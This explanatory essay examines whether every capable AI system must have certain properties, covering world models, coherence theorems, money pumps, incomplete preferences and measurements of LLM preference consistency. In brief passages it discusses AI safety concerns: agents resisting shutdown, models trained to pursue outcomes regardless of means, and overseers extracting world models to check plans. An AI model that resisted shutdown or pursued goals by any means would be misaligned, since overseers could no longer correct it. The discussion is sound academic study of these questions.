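# Must every capable AI system share certain properties? The evidence for universal claims

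## What does it mean to say that every capable system must share a property?

Researchers in artificial intelligence, economics, control engineering and philosophy have argued that any sufficiently capable system must have certain properties, whatever its design. The proposed properties are maximising expected utility, seeking power, containing a model of the world, using the same concepts as other minds, and forming the same internal representations as other networks. Some of these arguments rest on theorems, others on measurements of existing AI models, and a few mostly on the definitions of their terms.

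A thermostat is one of the simplest systems over which people have had this argument. It turns the heating on when its sensor falls below one temperature and off when the sensor rises above another, for example 20 °C and 21 °C. Richard Kennaway argues in *Without models* that it can do this well without containing a model of the room. By a model he means signals inside the controller that relate to each other as the corresponding features of the outside world do. A thermostat has only one reading and one switching rule, and nothing in it corresponds to the size of the room, the sun coming through the window or the strength of the radiator. The designer had to know that the heating should go on when the room is cold, but the thermostat does not contain that knowledge.

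*From Maps to Metabolism* (2026), a critique of the view that minds are computations, takes the opposite position in passing, saying that a thermostat does contain a model of room temperature "in the relevant sense". This would be true under a definition proposed earlier by a commenter on Kennaway's essay, in which a controller has a model of its surroundings whenever knowing the controller's state lets you describe the surroundings more briefly. A temperature sensor meets that definition by itself. Kennaway replied that a thermometer meets it too and controls nothing, so a model in this sense cannot explain the control. Both sides agree about what thermostats do but disagree about what should count as a model.

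### Necessity, typicality and convergence

Suppose everyone accepts Kennaway's meaning of "model" and takes "well" to mean that the device keeps the room between 19 and 25 °C, as in an example from *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025). One could still make three different claims.

A *necessity claim* is the claim that no system can reach the stated level of capability without the property. Here, the claim would be that no device can keep the room in that range without containing a model of the room. An ordinary thermostat does so without a model, and one such counterexample is enough to refute the claim.

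A *typicality claim* holds that most capable systems have the property. The thermostat doesn't refute this claim, because "most" allows exceptions, but the claim needs to specify how to count systems. Counting the devices on people's walls, the designs in engineering journals, or every program that would fit on the thermostat's chip may give three different answers.

According to a *convergence claim*, systems grow more alike in some respect as they become more capable. For example, manufacturers competing to offer steadier temperatures and lower bills might all end up building weather forecasts into their thermostats.

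If every capable system must have a property, then typical capable systems have it, but a property can be typical without being necessary. An engineer might open a thousand good controllers and find a model of the room in every one, yet the next design may work without one. If the thousand firms that made them all copied the same circuit, the agreement is mainly evidence about copying. Convergence among ten brands is even weaker evidence, because most possible designs are never manufactured. Necessity doesn't imply much convergence either, because every controller might need a model of the room even as those models became less alike.

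### Agents, environments and networks

The formal versions of these claims use a few terms from decision theory and machine learning. An *agent* is anything that takes in information and chooses actions, such as a thermostat, a chess program or a person. Its *environment* is whatever the actions affect. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) uses a standard description of an environment, which consists of a set of states (the room is at 18 °C with the window open), a set of actions (heating on, heating off), and the probability that a given action in a given state leads to each possible next state.

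A *policy* is the rule that gives the agent's action for each situation, and for each goal if the agent can take instructions. A thermostat's policy can be written on one line, but a delivery robot's has to cover every corridor it might be in and every address someone might give it.

*Reward* is a number that the agent receives after acting, usually as a training signal. A heating controller, for example, might get one point for each minute the temperature is in range. A *utility function* assigns a number to each outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. A household that rates warm and cheap at 10, warm and expensive at 7, and cold at 0 has a utility function, even though it never receives these points.

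*Regret* is how far an agent's performance falls short of the best possible performance. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) defines a normalised version as 1 − V/B, where V is the agent's probability of success and B is the highest probability that any policy could achieve (the paper uses different letters). If the best controller keeps the room in range on 90 nights out of 100, and the actual one does so on 81, regret is 1 − 0.81/0.90 = 0.1. A limit on regret is a useful definition of "capable" because it doesn't depend on how the system works inside.

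A neural network turns an input into an output through several layers of numbers. In claims about the inside of a network, its *representation* of an input is the pattern of numbers that the input produces in a layer. A photograph of a dog might produce a list of a thousand numbers, and a photograph of a wolf a fairly similar list.

### Three places where a claim can turn true or false

Much of the argument is about the definition of "capable". In an exercise by Kennaway, a candle next to the thermostat keeps its sensor five degrees warmer than the rest of the room. The thermostat still switches at 20 and 21 °C, so the room settles at 15 to 16 °C. The device does its job perfectly if that job is to keep the sensor in range, but fails if the job is to keep people warm in rooms that may contain candles. A controller with some model of the room and its heat sources could do better at the second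 job. A claim that every capable system must have some property can therefore fail under an easy standard of capability but become plausible again under a harder one. Similarly, Richens and colleagues proved that agents capable of achieving goals with several steps contain world models, but that an agent pursuing only immediate results needs no such model.

Choosing the most general definition available does not avoid this problem. In 2007, Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed defining intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, with simple environments counting for more. An environment is simple if a short computer program can produce it, so the measure depends on the choice of programming language. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Jan Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows that for every policy, some weighting of this kind makes that policy the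 only optimal one. These weightings are contrived, and nobody would choose them for a practical test, but the definition allows them. A statement about "the most intelligent agents" can therefore be true under one weighting and false under another. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) also objects that an agent's score comes almost entirely from environments with a complexity of 100 or below, although almost all environments are more complex than that.

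The answer depends just as much on which systems the claim covers. If it covers every possible program, a program that answers questions correctly need not contain a procedure for working out the answers, because a lookup table that lists each tested question with its answer behaves identically on the test. Alfred Harwood's *Ruling Out Lookup Tables* (2025) shows that a limit on program length can exclude such tables. A table needs an entry for every input and output in the test, so it grows with the test, while a program that calculates the answers stays the same length. With 100 questions and 100 answers, all different, even the most compressed table takes up 200 × log₂ 200 bits, or about 1,530. A shorter program that passes all 100 tests cannot be a lookup table. Harwood calls this result very weak, because the program might still compute a function other than the intended one that happens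 to agree on those 100 inputs, but it does establish a fact about the program's structure from its behaviour and a modest assumption about its length.

One can also restrict the claim to certain environments. The alignment researcher John Wentworth argues in *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem* (2022) that a disproof carries little weight if it treats the environment as an arbitrary program, because the real world has a lot of regular structure, such as a limit on how fast information travels.

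The shared property can be behavioural or internal. An observer can check a behavioural property, such as whether an agent's choices contradict each other, by watching for long enough. An internal property can differ between systems that give the same answers, such as a lookup table and a program that calculates them. Wentworth is interested in internal properties. He asks whether a system that robustly steers distant parts of the world into a narrow range of outcomes will very probably contain a distinct world model and a distinct search process, and he warns that a proof of mere behavioural equivalence "gets no credit". A commenter replied by describing how to replace an agent that first builds a model of the world and then plans with it. The replacement samples many candidate models, adjusts its plan slightly in response to each, and arrives at the same plan without ever storing a best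 model, though it generally needs more computation. If this construction works, separate modelling and planning are not necessary for success, but they could still be typical, or necessary for agents with limited computing power.

A property can also exist only in an observer's description. Virgo and colleagues revisit the "good regulator theorem" from a 1970 paper titled "Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". They prove that whenever an agent keeps things within some acceptable set of states, an observer can consistently describe it as having beliefs about its environment and updating them. The proof covers thermostats and detectives, whose attributed beliefs shift with every clue in the detective's case. It also covers a doorstop, which has a single state and is described as having a single belief that never changes. Virgo and colleagues call the doorstop's model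 trivial and stress that the observer chooses the description. The claim is universal, but we learn almost nothing about the doorstop from it.

Anyone who reads that "capable agents have world models" therefore needs to know which kind of property the writer means. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) describes "world model" as a still ambiguous term, with uses ranging from predictive models of dynamics to video generators and learned simulators. Richens and colleagues use it narrowly, for an approximation of the environment's transition probabilities that can be used to predict the results of actions.

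### Selection theorems

In *Selection Theorems* (2021), Wentworth introduced the term *selection theorem* for a result about the kind of agent that a selection process will favour across a broad class of environments. The process may be natural selection, neural network training or competition for profit. *Understanding Selection Theorems* (2022) gives the everyday examples of a researcher who scraps some AI designs and keeps others, and a market in which some traders thrive and others go bankrupt. A selection theorem describes the agent's components, what passes between them, or how they relate to the underlying physical system. Wentworth's leading example is the family of coherence theorems, which connect maximising expected utility with strategies that no alternative beats outright.

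In its strict form, a selection theorem proves a necessity claim, that systems which do well by a stated standard must have a stated structure. Wentworth uses the term more loosely, to include results about "most" of the best solutions, which are typicality claims. A selection theorem can also support a convergence claim. Nayebi proves that, if agents carry no superfluous internal distinctions, any two whose regret shrinks towards zero end up making the same distinctions relevant to their decisions, apart from how each encodes them. None of these theorems shows that evolution, or a particular training method, actually favours the standard in the theorem, so that needs a separate argument.

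### Four questions for any universal claim

A reader can put the same four questions to each of the arguments about capable systems.

1. What exactly have researchers proved? Nayebi points out that classical results in control theory show that an optimal controller *can* work by keeping track of beliefs about its environment. They do not show that it has to.
2. Do real systems meet the assumptions? The theorem of Richens and colleagues assumes that the agent observes the complete state of its environment, which a robot with one camera does not.
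3. What have researchers observed, and in which systems? A hundred language models that learned from much the same text by much the same method are not a hundred independent cases, which limits any statistical inference from them to AI systems in general.
4. Would the conclusion survive another reasonable definition of capability? Nayebi's results force an agent to track only those distinctions on which its tasks depend, so a different set of tasks can force a different structure.

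Whether a property is universal matters for AI safety because developers can test only the systems they have. If a property holds for every capable system, they can rely on it, or prepare for it, in systems that do not exist yet. For example, Richens and colleagues suggest that if capable agents must contain accurate world models, overseers could extract those models to check an agent's plans, and that the models would get more accurate as the agents got better.

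A reader's review beneath *Selection Theorems* compares the goal of proving that every capable system shares a property to a well-known result about sorting. Ten items can arrive in 3,628,800 different orders. Each comparison between two items has two outcomes, so 21 comparisons can distinguish at most 2,097,152 orders, which is too few. Any program that sorts ten items by comparing them, including one that nobody has written, must therefore sometimes make at least 22 comparisons. The result does not apply to a program that sorts numbers into bins by their digits, because that program never compares two items.

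## Must a capable agent maximise expected utility?

An agent maximises expected utility if it averages the utilities of each option's possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities, and chooses the option with the highest average. An even chance of an outcome worth 10 or one worth 0 has an expected utility of 5, so such an agent prefers it to a sure outcome worth 4. Many writers on AI safety have argued that any sufficiently capable agent will behave as if it worked this way, whatever it wants.

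The computer scientist Steve Omohundro made the argument in 2007, and the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky gave a widely cited version in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017). The first premise is that if an agent's choices are not consistent with maximising any expected utility, then in some situations it will follow a *dominated* strategy, meaning that another available strategy would have been better in some respect the agent cares about and worse in none. The second premise is that capable agents do not follow dominated strategies.

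In one of Yudkowsky's examples, Alice starts with eight apples and one orange. She trades the eight apples for two oranges, then one orange for two apples, then another orange for three apples. She now has five apples and one orange, so she has lost three apples and gained nothing. She is worse off however much she likes oranges. Her first trade valued an orange at no less than four apples, and her later trades valued one at no more than two or three. Sticking to any single rate of exchange would have prevented the loss. Yudkowsky extends the reasoning to uncertain outcomes, where the consistent weights turn out to be probabilities.

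The conclusion is about behaviour, so Alice need not have a price for oranges in her head. Yudkowsky also accepts that perfect consistency usually takes too much computation. He argues that people will not be able to spot the remaining inconsistencies of a machine much more capable than they are, so it will look to them like an expected-utility maximiser. This claim is more modest than one about how every capable agent works, and it is harder to refute.

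### What the theorems prove

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved the best-known theorem in the 1940s. It is about preferences between *lotteries*, which are lists of outcomes with a probability for each. X ≽ Y means that the agent likes lottery X at least as much as lottery Y. X ≻ Y means that it strictly prefers X, so X ≽ Y holds and Y ≽ X does not. The lottery pX + (1 − p)Z gives X with probability p and Z otherwise. There are four axioms:

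- *Completeness*: the agent can compare any two lotteries. For all X and Y, X ≽ Y or Y ≽ X.
- *Transitivity*: the comparisons line up. If X ≽ Y and Y ≽ Z, then X ≽ Z.
- *Independence*: mixing the same third lottery into both options does not change which one the agent prefers. If X ≻ Y and 0 < p < 1, then pX + (1 − p)Z ≻ pY + (1 − p)Z.
- *Continuity*: nothing is infinitely better or worse than anything else. If X ≻ Y ≻ Z, there are probabilities p and q, strictly between 0 and 1, such that pX + (1 − p)Z ≻ Y ≻ qX + (1 − q)Z.

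The theorem is that an agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function u such that

X ≽ Y exactly when Σ P(o | X) u(o) ≥ Σ P(o | Y) u(o),

where the sums run over the possible outcomes o. An agent that breaks even one axiom is therefore not an expected-utility maximiser over those lotteries. But the theorem only connects two descriptions of an agent's preferences. It contains nothing about losses, and so gives no reason why an agent should obey the axioms.

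Leonard Savage's theorem has the same form, but Savage derives the agent's probabilities from its preferences instead of taking them as given. Abraham Wald's *complete class theorem* does deal with losses. It states that a policy for acting on observations is undominated if and only if it maximises expected utility under some assignment of positive probabilities to the possible circumstances. Yudkowsky calls this theorem "the real argument".

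In 2023 the philosopher Elliott Thornley reviewed the results people had cited for the first premise and argued that none establishes it. Some deal only with preferences, others deal only with losses, and Wald's theorem assumes part of what it would need to prove.

| Result | Conclusion | Connection with avoidable losses |
|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem | Preferences fit expected utility if they satisfy the four axioms | None |
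| Savage's theorem | The same, with probabilities derived from preferences | None |
| Cox's theorem | Degrees of belief that satisfy certain axioms behave like probabilities | None |
| Dutch book arguments | Beliefs must obey the laws of probability | An agent that breaks these laws will accept bets that lose money for certain, but its preferences can still be incomplete |
| Complete class theorem | An undominated policy maximises expected utility | Direct, but only for agents whose preferences are already complete and transitive |

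Yudkowsky illustrates the Dutch book arguments with someone who gives a coin a 60% chance of landing heads and a 70% chance of landing tails. He offers them 0.8 apples if it lands heads and 0.8 apples if it lands tails, in exchange for one apple now. They value the offer at 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 1.04 apples, so they accept and lose 0.2 apples however the coin lands.

### Paying to go round in a circle

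Defenders of the axioms connect preferences with losses using *money pumps*, series of offers that lead an agent to pay for something it could have kept for free. In Yudkowsky's example, a diner who is about to receive a slice of mushroom pizza prefers onion to pineapple, pineapple to mushroom, and mushroom to onion.

1. He pays a penny to have pineapple instead of mushroom.
2. He swaps the pineapple for onion, at no charge.
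3. He swaps the onion for mushroom, also at no charge.

He has the slice he started with and one penny less. Arbital's *Coherence theorems* gives Omohundro's version, in which someone with circular preferences among San Francisco, San Jose and Oakland wastes a lot of money on taxis.

A diner who knows the whole series of offers in advance can escape. He can predict that he would accept the third swap, so accepting the second would leave him with mushroom. He prefers the pineapple he is holding, so he declines the second swap. He has paid a penny for pineapple, which was worth it to him.

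Johan Gustafsson's book *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) defends the axioms as requirements of rationality, and contains a pump that works even on agents with foresight. In the pizza example, the diner holds mushroom and knows that he will get three offers, which stop as soon as he accepts one. The first is to keep the mushroom for a penny, the second is to swap it for onion, and the third is to swap it for pineapple. The diner reasons backwards from the third offer, where he would take the pineapple because he prefers it to mushroom. The second offer is therefore a choice between onion and pineapple, and he would take the onion. So the first offer is a choice between mushroom minus a penny and onion. If he prefers mushroom to onion by more than a penny, he pays. He could have kept his slice for free by refusing every offer, but because his preferences are circular, he cannot count on himself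 to do so.

This is a strong argument against cyclic preferences, and Thornley does not dispute it. To reach expected utility, a defender must still establish the other axioms, and most of the dispute has been about completeness.

### Options that an agent cannot rank

An agent that always chooses when it has to can still violate completeness, because it can lack a preference between two options in two ways. Someone who is indifferent between two pots of ten dollars will prefer either pot if a dollar is added to it. Someone who cannot decide between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album may still be unable to decide if the egg comes with a dollar. Thornley calls the second attitude a *preferential gap*, and it violates completeness.

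Let A be the egg with a dollar, A-minus the egg alone, and B the album. The agent starts with A. It prefers A to A-minus but cannot rank B against either.

1. Someone offers B in exchange for A. The agent does not prefer A, so it may accept.
2. Someone then offers A-minus in exchange for B. The agent does not prefer B, so it may accept again.

If it accepts both, it has lost a dollar for nothing. Thornley proposes a policy of never choosing an option that is strictly worse than one the agent has already turned down. When the agent takes B, it turns down A. A-minus is strictly worse than A, so the agent refuses the second offer and keeps the album. Refusing leaves the agent no worse off by its own standards, because it never preferred A-minus to B.

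Thornley proves that the policy never forces an agent to act against its preferences, provided the agent's strict preferences are transitive, it knows which offers are coming, and it can reason backwards from the last one. Suppose the agent has turned down A and now has to choose between B and C. The policy rules out B because it is worse than A, which leaves C. If the agent likes C even less than B, then both are worse than A, and an agent with foresight would have kept A and never reached this choice.

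Gustafsson agrees that the two-step pump is weak, because the agent may stop after the first swap, and then the exploiter has only traded an album for an egg. He therefore constructs a pump in which the agent has to go along. The agent holds A and will get up to four offers, which again stop as soon as it accepts one. They are A-minus, then something slightly worse than A-minus, then B, then B-minus, which is slightly worse than B. Gustafsson argues that the agent should be cautious and avoid any path that might turn out worse than the alternative and cannot turn out better. It reasons as follows:

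- At the fourth offer it cannot rank B-minus against A, so it might end up with either.
- Refusing the third offer therefore risks getting B-minus instead of B, with no prospect of anything it prefers to B. It would accept B.
- At the second offer it cannot rank the even worse egg against B, so it might end up with either.
- Refusing the first offer therefore risks getting the even worse egg instead of A-minus, with no prospect of anything it prefers to A-minus. It accepts A-minus.

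The agent has paid for an egg it already owned. But Thornley's policy also blocks this money pump. An agent that has refused B will not accept B-minus, and one that has refused A-minus will not accept anything worse. Refusing the first offer can therefore lead only to A or B, so the agent has no reason to pay.

Gustafsson's argument depends on *decision-tree separability*, the principle that only the options still open should affect whether a choice is rational. An option the agent gave up earlier is a sunk cost, so A should not matter once it is gone. Thornley's policy violates this principle, which Gustafsson defends. Even if he is right about rationality, the argument about AI needs the further premise that capable machines *will* ignore the options they have turned down. Remembering a refused offer does not look like a lack of capability, and an engineer could build an agent that does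 it. Gustafsson also argues that the likelihood of meeting a money pump is irrelevant, because rationality should not depend on luck. That likelihood matters a great deal for a prediction about machines, since training can only remove a weakness that makes the machine perform worse.

### The search for a coherence theorem

Yudkowsky replied to Thornley by assembling the missing theorem. He inferred that preferences must be transitive because agents with circular preferences lose money. He argued that they must also be complete, because if an agent cannot rank two goods, an exploiter can swap them in whichever direction helps to complete a money pump. He wrote that combining these results with the complete class theorem gives a coherence theorem.

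Thornley answered that the first step establishes only *acyclicity*, the absence of circles of strict preference, and not transitivity. In Gustafsson's example of the difference, a coffee drinker who cares only about taste cannot tell one lump of sugar from two, or two from three, so she is indifferent within each pair. Yet she can tell one from three, and strictly prefers three. Her preferences contain no circle of strict preference, but they are not transitive. Gustafsson has another money pump against such preferences, although it assumes completeness. As for Yudkowsky's second step, an agent that follows Thornley's policy does not let anyone swap its goods in whatever direction they like.

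Another commenter proved a small theorem. Suppose an agent puts a price, positive or negative, on moving from any possible world to any other, and no round trip ever makes it pay a positive total. Then if it would pay to move from the first world to the second, and from the second to the third, it must demand payment to move from the third back to the first. Otherwise the round trip would be a money pump. Thornley accepted the theorem but pointed out that it does not show that the agent maximises expected utility. As the commenter acknowledged, the theorem also assumes completeness, because the agent has a price for every move. The two ended up agreeing about the mathematics but still disagreed about whether earlier writers had made a mistake or had just left an assumption unstated, as people often do when they put a theorem into English.

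Yudkowsky objected for a different reason. He wrote that the complete class theorem also does not apply to a rock, because a rock has no preferences, and that nobody would call that a refutation. He wanted an example of what a powerful agent actually does in a couple of situations that is incoherent and yet not dominated.

In the example of the egg and the album, suppose that an agent facing single choices always takes A over A-minus, but takes B about half the time when the alternative is either A or A-minus. No expected-utility maximiser with a fixed utility function over these three prizes behaves like this. If it sometimes chooses A and sometimes B, they must have equal utility, and then it would always choose B over A-minus. Thornley's policy allows this pattern and still protects the agent whenever someone arranges the same choices into a pump. But the example is small, and some commenters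 thought that such an agent was very close to an expected-utility maximiser, since a rule for breaking ties would turn it into one. Thornley replied that an agent can have any number of gaps, and that one with many could behave quite differently. He conceded that people who set out to build the most powerful agent they can may well end up with something close to an expected-utility maximiser, but he rejects the idea that an agent that doesn't start out as one must become one to avoid losses.

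*Let's look for coherence theorems* shows that the general claim fails even for agents with complete preferences over outcomes. It refutes the conjecture that, in any one-player game, every strategy that does not maximise expected utility is dominated. The counterexample is a game with a hidden whole number. The player can refuse to play and get 0, or name a number. Naming the hidden number gets −1, and naming any other gets +1.

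Refusing is not dominated, because whichever number n the player might name, refusing does better if the hidden number is n. Yet refusing does not maximise expected utility under any probabilities and any utility function that ranks the outcomes in the right order. Let g be the gain in utility from 0 to +1, and l the loss from 0 to −1. Naming n is better than refusing by

(1 − P(n)) g − P(n) l = g − P(n)(g + l).

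There are infinitely many numbers and their probabilities add up to 1, so some of them have a probability below g/(g + l), and naming one of those is better than refusing.

A commenter objected that it does seem wrong to turn down every bet, however good the odds, merely because a loss is possible. The author replied that the notion of "odds" is part of what a coherence theorem should establish. The counterexample depends on a game of unlimited length. The author derives the desired result from the complete class theorem for games in which only the first move matters, but did not know whether it holds for games with a fixed maximum length.

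### Can gaps in an agent's preferences last?

Thornley has proposed using preferential gaps to design an AI that lets people shut it down. The proposal would fail if capable agents tended to replace those gaps with complete preferences.

John Wentworth once argued that incomplete preferences were harmless. In *Why Not Subagents?*, he and David Lorell retract this and argue that agents with such preferences have an incentive to complete them. They imagine themselves as a committee of two that accepts a new pizza only if both members prefer it to the current one. These are their utilities for three of the toppings:

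| | Mushroom | Pepperoni | Anchovy |
|---|---|---|---|
| John | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| David | 1 | 2 | 3 |

John and David both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. But John vetoes any trade from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any trade from anchovy to pepperoni, so they miss chances to go from mushroom to pepperoni in two steps. Before trading starts, they could sign a contract under which John gives up his veto with some probability and David gives up his with another. If they choose the probabilities so that they end up with anchovy exactly as often as before, the only effect is that they sometimes get pepperoni instead of mushroom. Both gain, and each time they give up a veto they fill a gap in the committee's preferences. Wentworth and Lorell argue that preferences like these are therefore unstable, and that only a utility maximiser's preferences are stable.

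Thornley answered that the loss comes from the committee's short-sighted rule, not from the gaps. A committee that could foresee both offers would accept the anchovy to get the pepperoni, and one that could not would never learn what it had missed, so it would have no reason to change. *Why Not Subagents?* allows for a third possibility, that a far-sighted designer or training process shapes a short-sighted agent. Thornley accepts that the argument can work there, but only with an assumption about which offers are likely. Suppose an agent that chooses A has a 50% chance of being offered a swap for an improved B, and an agent that chooses B has a 50% chance of being offered a swap for an improved A. If the agent chooses A with probability p, it misses an improvement with probability 0.5p + 0.5(1 − p) = 0.5, whatever p is, so a fixed preference would not help. If the chance is instead 60% after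 choosing A and 40% after choosing B, always choosing B reduces the misses to 40%. Whether training fills in the gaps therefore depends on the situations in training, and no general theorem settles that.

Petersen's *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023) formalises Thornley's side of the argument. It proposes a rule under which the agent picks any currently acceptable plan that was not strictly worse than another such plan at an earlier stage. Petersen proves that an agent following this rule never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain, even with incomplete preferences. The proofs cover both agents that follow the plan that currently looks best and agents that reason backwards from their own future choices, and they extend to uncertain outcomes. The agent's preferences need not be transitive, but no circle of "at least as good as" comparisons may contain a strict preference.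 Petersen also shows that a simpler rule, which ignores earlier stages, can fail for agents that reason backwards.

These results refute the necessity claim in its plain form, since they describe agents that avoid dominated strategies without maximising any expected utility over outcomes. But the rule narrows the agent's later choices each time it turns something down, so after enough choices it might act as if its preferences were complete. Petersen compares the agent to a mule that cannot rank hay against water. Once the mule starts walking towards the hay, an observer can predict where it will end up, but the mule was free to choose either at the start. Petersen proves that no narrowing occurs if no new options appear, and that the narrowing is limited for agents that meet options they had never thought of. A critic in the comments on *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* replied that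 the rule only moves all the narrowing to the first moment, when the agent picks its plan.

Incomplete preferences also raise a problem that does not involve money pumps. Nau's *The shape of incomplete preferences* showed that dropping completeness from a standard set of axioms replaces the single expected utility with a set of them. Suppose an agent has two utility functions and prefers one option to another exactly when both give it a higher average. A coin flip between a prize that scores 3 on the first function and 0 on the second, and a prize that scores 0 and 3, averages 1.5 on each. The agent therefore prefers the flip to a sure prize that scores 1 on both, even though it does not prefer either of the flip's possible prizes to the sure one. Lederman's *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023) proved that the problem is general. An agent whose preferences are incomplete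 over a rich enough range of outcomes must violate either the independence axiom or the principle that anyone who prefers one lottery to another must prefer some outcome of the first to some outcome of the second. This is a reason to doubt that such preferences are rational, but it does not make the agent lose anything.

### Independence and sticking to a plan

There is a separate money-pump argument for the independence axiom. In a version of the Allais paradox, many people would rather have $1 million for certain than a 90% chance of $5 million, but would also rather have a 45% chance of $5 million than a 50% chance of $1 million. If $0 has utility 0, the first preference requires u($1m) > 0.9 u($5m). The second requires 0.45 u($5m) > 0.5 u($1m), and doubling both sides gives 0.9 u($5m) > u($1m), which contradicts the first inequality.

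To exploit someone with both preferences, Yudkowsky tosses a coin. They get nothing if it lands heads, and if it lands tails they get whichever prize a switch is set to, either a sure $1 million or a 90% chance of $5 million. Before the toss they are choosing between a 50% chance of $1 million and a 45% chance of $5 million, so they pay a penny to set the switch to the $5 million gamble. When the coin lands tails, they are choosing between a sure $1 million and a 90% chance of $5 million, so they pay another penny to set the switch back.

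*On The Independence Axiom* (2026) argues that this shows less than it seems to. It builds on Peter Hammond's 1988 result that an agent will satisfy independence if it carries out the plans it makes and, at each point, considers only what can still happen. An agent that carries out its plans but also considers what can no longer happen can violate independence safely. It decides before the toss to go for the $5 million, and when the coin lands tails it leaves the switch alone, because that was the plan. Decision theorists call this *resolute choice*. Economists and psychologists have also developed theories of choice that weaken independence, such as rank-dependent utility and cumulative prospect theory.

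Gustafsson rejects resolute choice and Thornley's policy for much the same reason. Hammond's second assumption is close to decision-tree separability. The arguments for completeness and for independence therefore both depend on whether a capable agent may let paths it can no longer take affect its choices, as people do when they keep a promise that has become inconvenient.

### A utility function for any behaviour

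The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah objects, on different grounds, that the conclusion is too easy to satisfy. A robot that only twitches at random perfectly maximises a utility function that assigns 1 to the exact history of the universe in which it makes those twitches and 0 to every other history. If the function instead assigns 1 to every history in which the robot follows its policy, the same reasoning covers situations that never arise. As Fernandez puts the argument in *Comment on coherence arguments do not imply goal directed*, every behaviour maximises some utility function, but not every behaviour is directed at a goal, so the fact that a system maximises one does not show that it has goals in the ordinary sense.

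Katja Grace illustrates the objection in AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (2021). Someone who pays to fly abroad and back ends up where they started with less money, but the airline hasn't money-pumped them, because they wanted the trip. The pizza diner might likewise enjoy swapping slices.

The claim rules nothing out unless something restricts the utility function. The function could, for example, depend only on the diner's final slice and the money he has left. If he began with 100 pennies, his choices then imply that he prefers mushroom with 99 pennies to mushroom with 100. This is a contradiction only if he likes money, as Yudkowsky explicitly assumes. The restriction therefore works only if we already know something about what the agent wants.

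Gustafsson faces the same problem, since an agent could avoid any money pump by treating "mushroom after a pleasant round of swaps" as a separate outcome. He counts two outcomes as different only if it is rational to care about the difference. That rule is reasonable in a theory of rationality, but a machine's preferences may depend on differences that no rational person would care about.

A third restriction limits the length of the utility function. The robot's utility function has to list its twitches, so it is as long as a record of the behaviour it is supposed to explain, much like the lookup tables that Harwood's limit on program length excludes. We would learn something about the agent from a utility function far shorter than a record of the behaviour it predicts, but none of the theorems shows that a capable agent must have one.

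These restrictions also affect the dispute about completeness. If utility can depend on whole histories, an agent that follows Thornley's policy maximises expected utility, since its utility function can assign lower utility to histories in which it takes A-minus after turning down A. The claim that every capable agent maximises expected utility is then true but does not predict what any agent will do. If utility can depend only on outcomes, the claim does make predictions, but Thornley's and Petersen's agents are counterexamples to it.

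Capable agents could still typically maximise expected utility, even if they don't have to. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* points out that the arguments apply only to agents with preferences that their own choices might thwart. Shah similarly holds that coherence arguments alone cannot show that AI will be dangerous. He thinks one must also argue that AI will pursue goals, and that there are plausible arguments that it will. One such argument is that developers increasingly reward models for results, such as code that passes its tests, which may train models to pursue outcomes regardless of how they reach them. Whether this happens depends on how training affects models, which researchers have begun to investigate by measuring how consistent existing models' choices are.

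## Do AI models become more coherent as they become more capable?

Researchers have measured two different properties of AI models under the name "coherence". One is *expected-utility coherence*, which a model has if its choices fit a utility function. The other is the consistency of a model's mistakes, measured by *error incoherence*, the share of its error that comes from random variation between attempts. Evidence about one property is not evidence about the other, because a model can have either without the other. For example, a model could consistently rank a cure for cancer above a kayak and a kayak above a coffee mug, yet break a program in a different way each time it tries to repair it. Another model could make the same mistake on every attempt and have no stable preferences.

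### Fitting a utility function to a model's choices

The best-known evidence on preferences comes from Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*. They put together 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%". They showed 23 language models two outcomes at a time, asked which they would prefer, and allowed only the answers "A" and "B". They asked about each pair they used 20 times, 10 times in each order. Their default procedure covers about 9,000 of the 124,750 possible pairs.

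They then fitted a *Thurstonian model*, in which the utility of each outcome varies randomly around a mean. The probability of choosing x over y is

P(x ≻ y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) ),

where μ is an outcome's mean utility, σ² is its variance, and Φ is the cumulative bell curve, which turns the result into a probability. If x has a mean one point higher than y and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose x about 84% of the time.

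Mazeika and colleagues tested whether the fitted utilities predicted choices between pairs of outcomes they had held back. The predictions were more accurate for more capable models, with a correlation of 0.76 between accuracy and the model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. They report that the predictions were right 92.0% of the time for GPT-4o, against 50.3% for a program that answered at random. Circular preferences, which money pumps exploit, were also rarer in more capable models, and in the largest models they appeared in fewer than 1% of sampled triples of outcomes.

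These results show only that the models rank outcomes consistently. To test whether their utilities also fit expected utility theory, the researchers added lotteries such as "50% chance of $100, 50% chance of $0" and compared each lottery's fitted utility with the average utility of its prizes. The gap tended to be smaller in models with higher MMLU scores, with a correlation of −0.87.

This finding about the models goes beyond the trivial fact that every behaviour maximises some utility function, because utility here can depend only on 500 fixed descriptions, and random answers do not fit. But a good fit doesn't show that a model's preferences are complete. One example is the agent that always prefers a Fabergé egg with a dollar to the egg alone, but picks a wedding album over either of them half the time. A Thurstonian model fits this agent almost perfectly if it gives the album a very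 large variance and the two egg options very small ones, so the preferential gap is treated as variance.

The same difficulty affects the order of the options. When GPT-4o had no clear preference, it often answered "A" whichever outcome came first, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured "B". Mazeika and colleagues interpret this as how a model expresses indifference when forced to choose, because averaging over both orders makes the fitted utilities much better at predicting other choices. That is good evidence that the model has no strong preference between the options. It could still have a gap in its preferences rather than indifference, and finding out would require improving one option slightly and asking again.

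### Changing the wording, the context and the options

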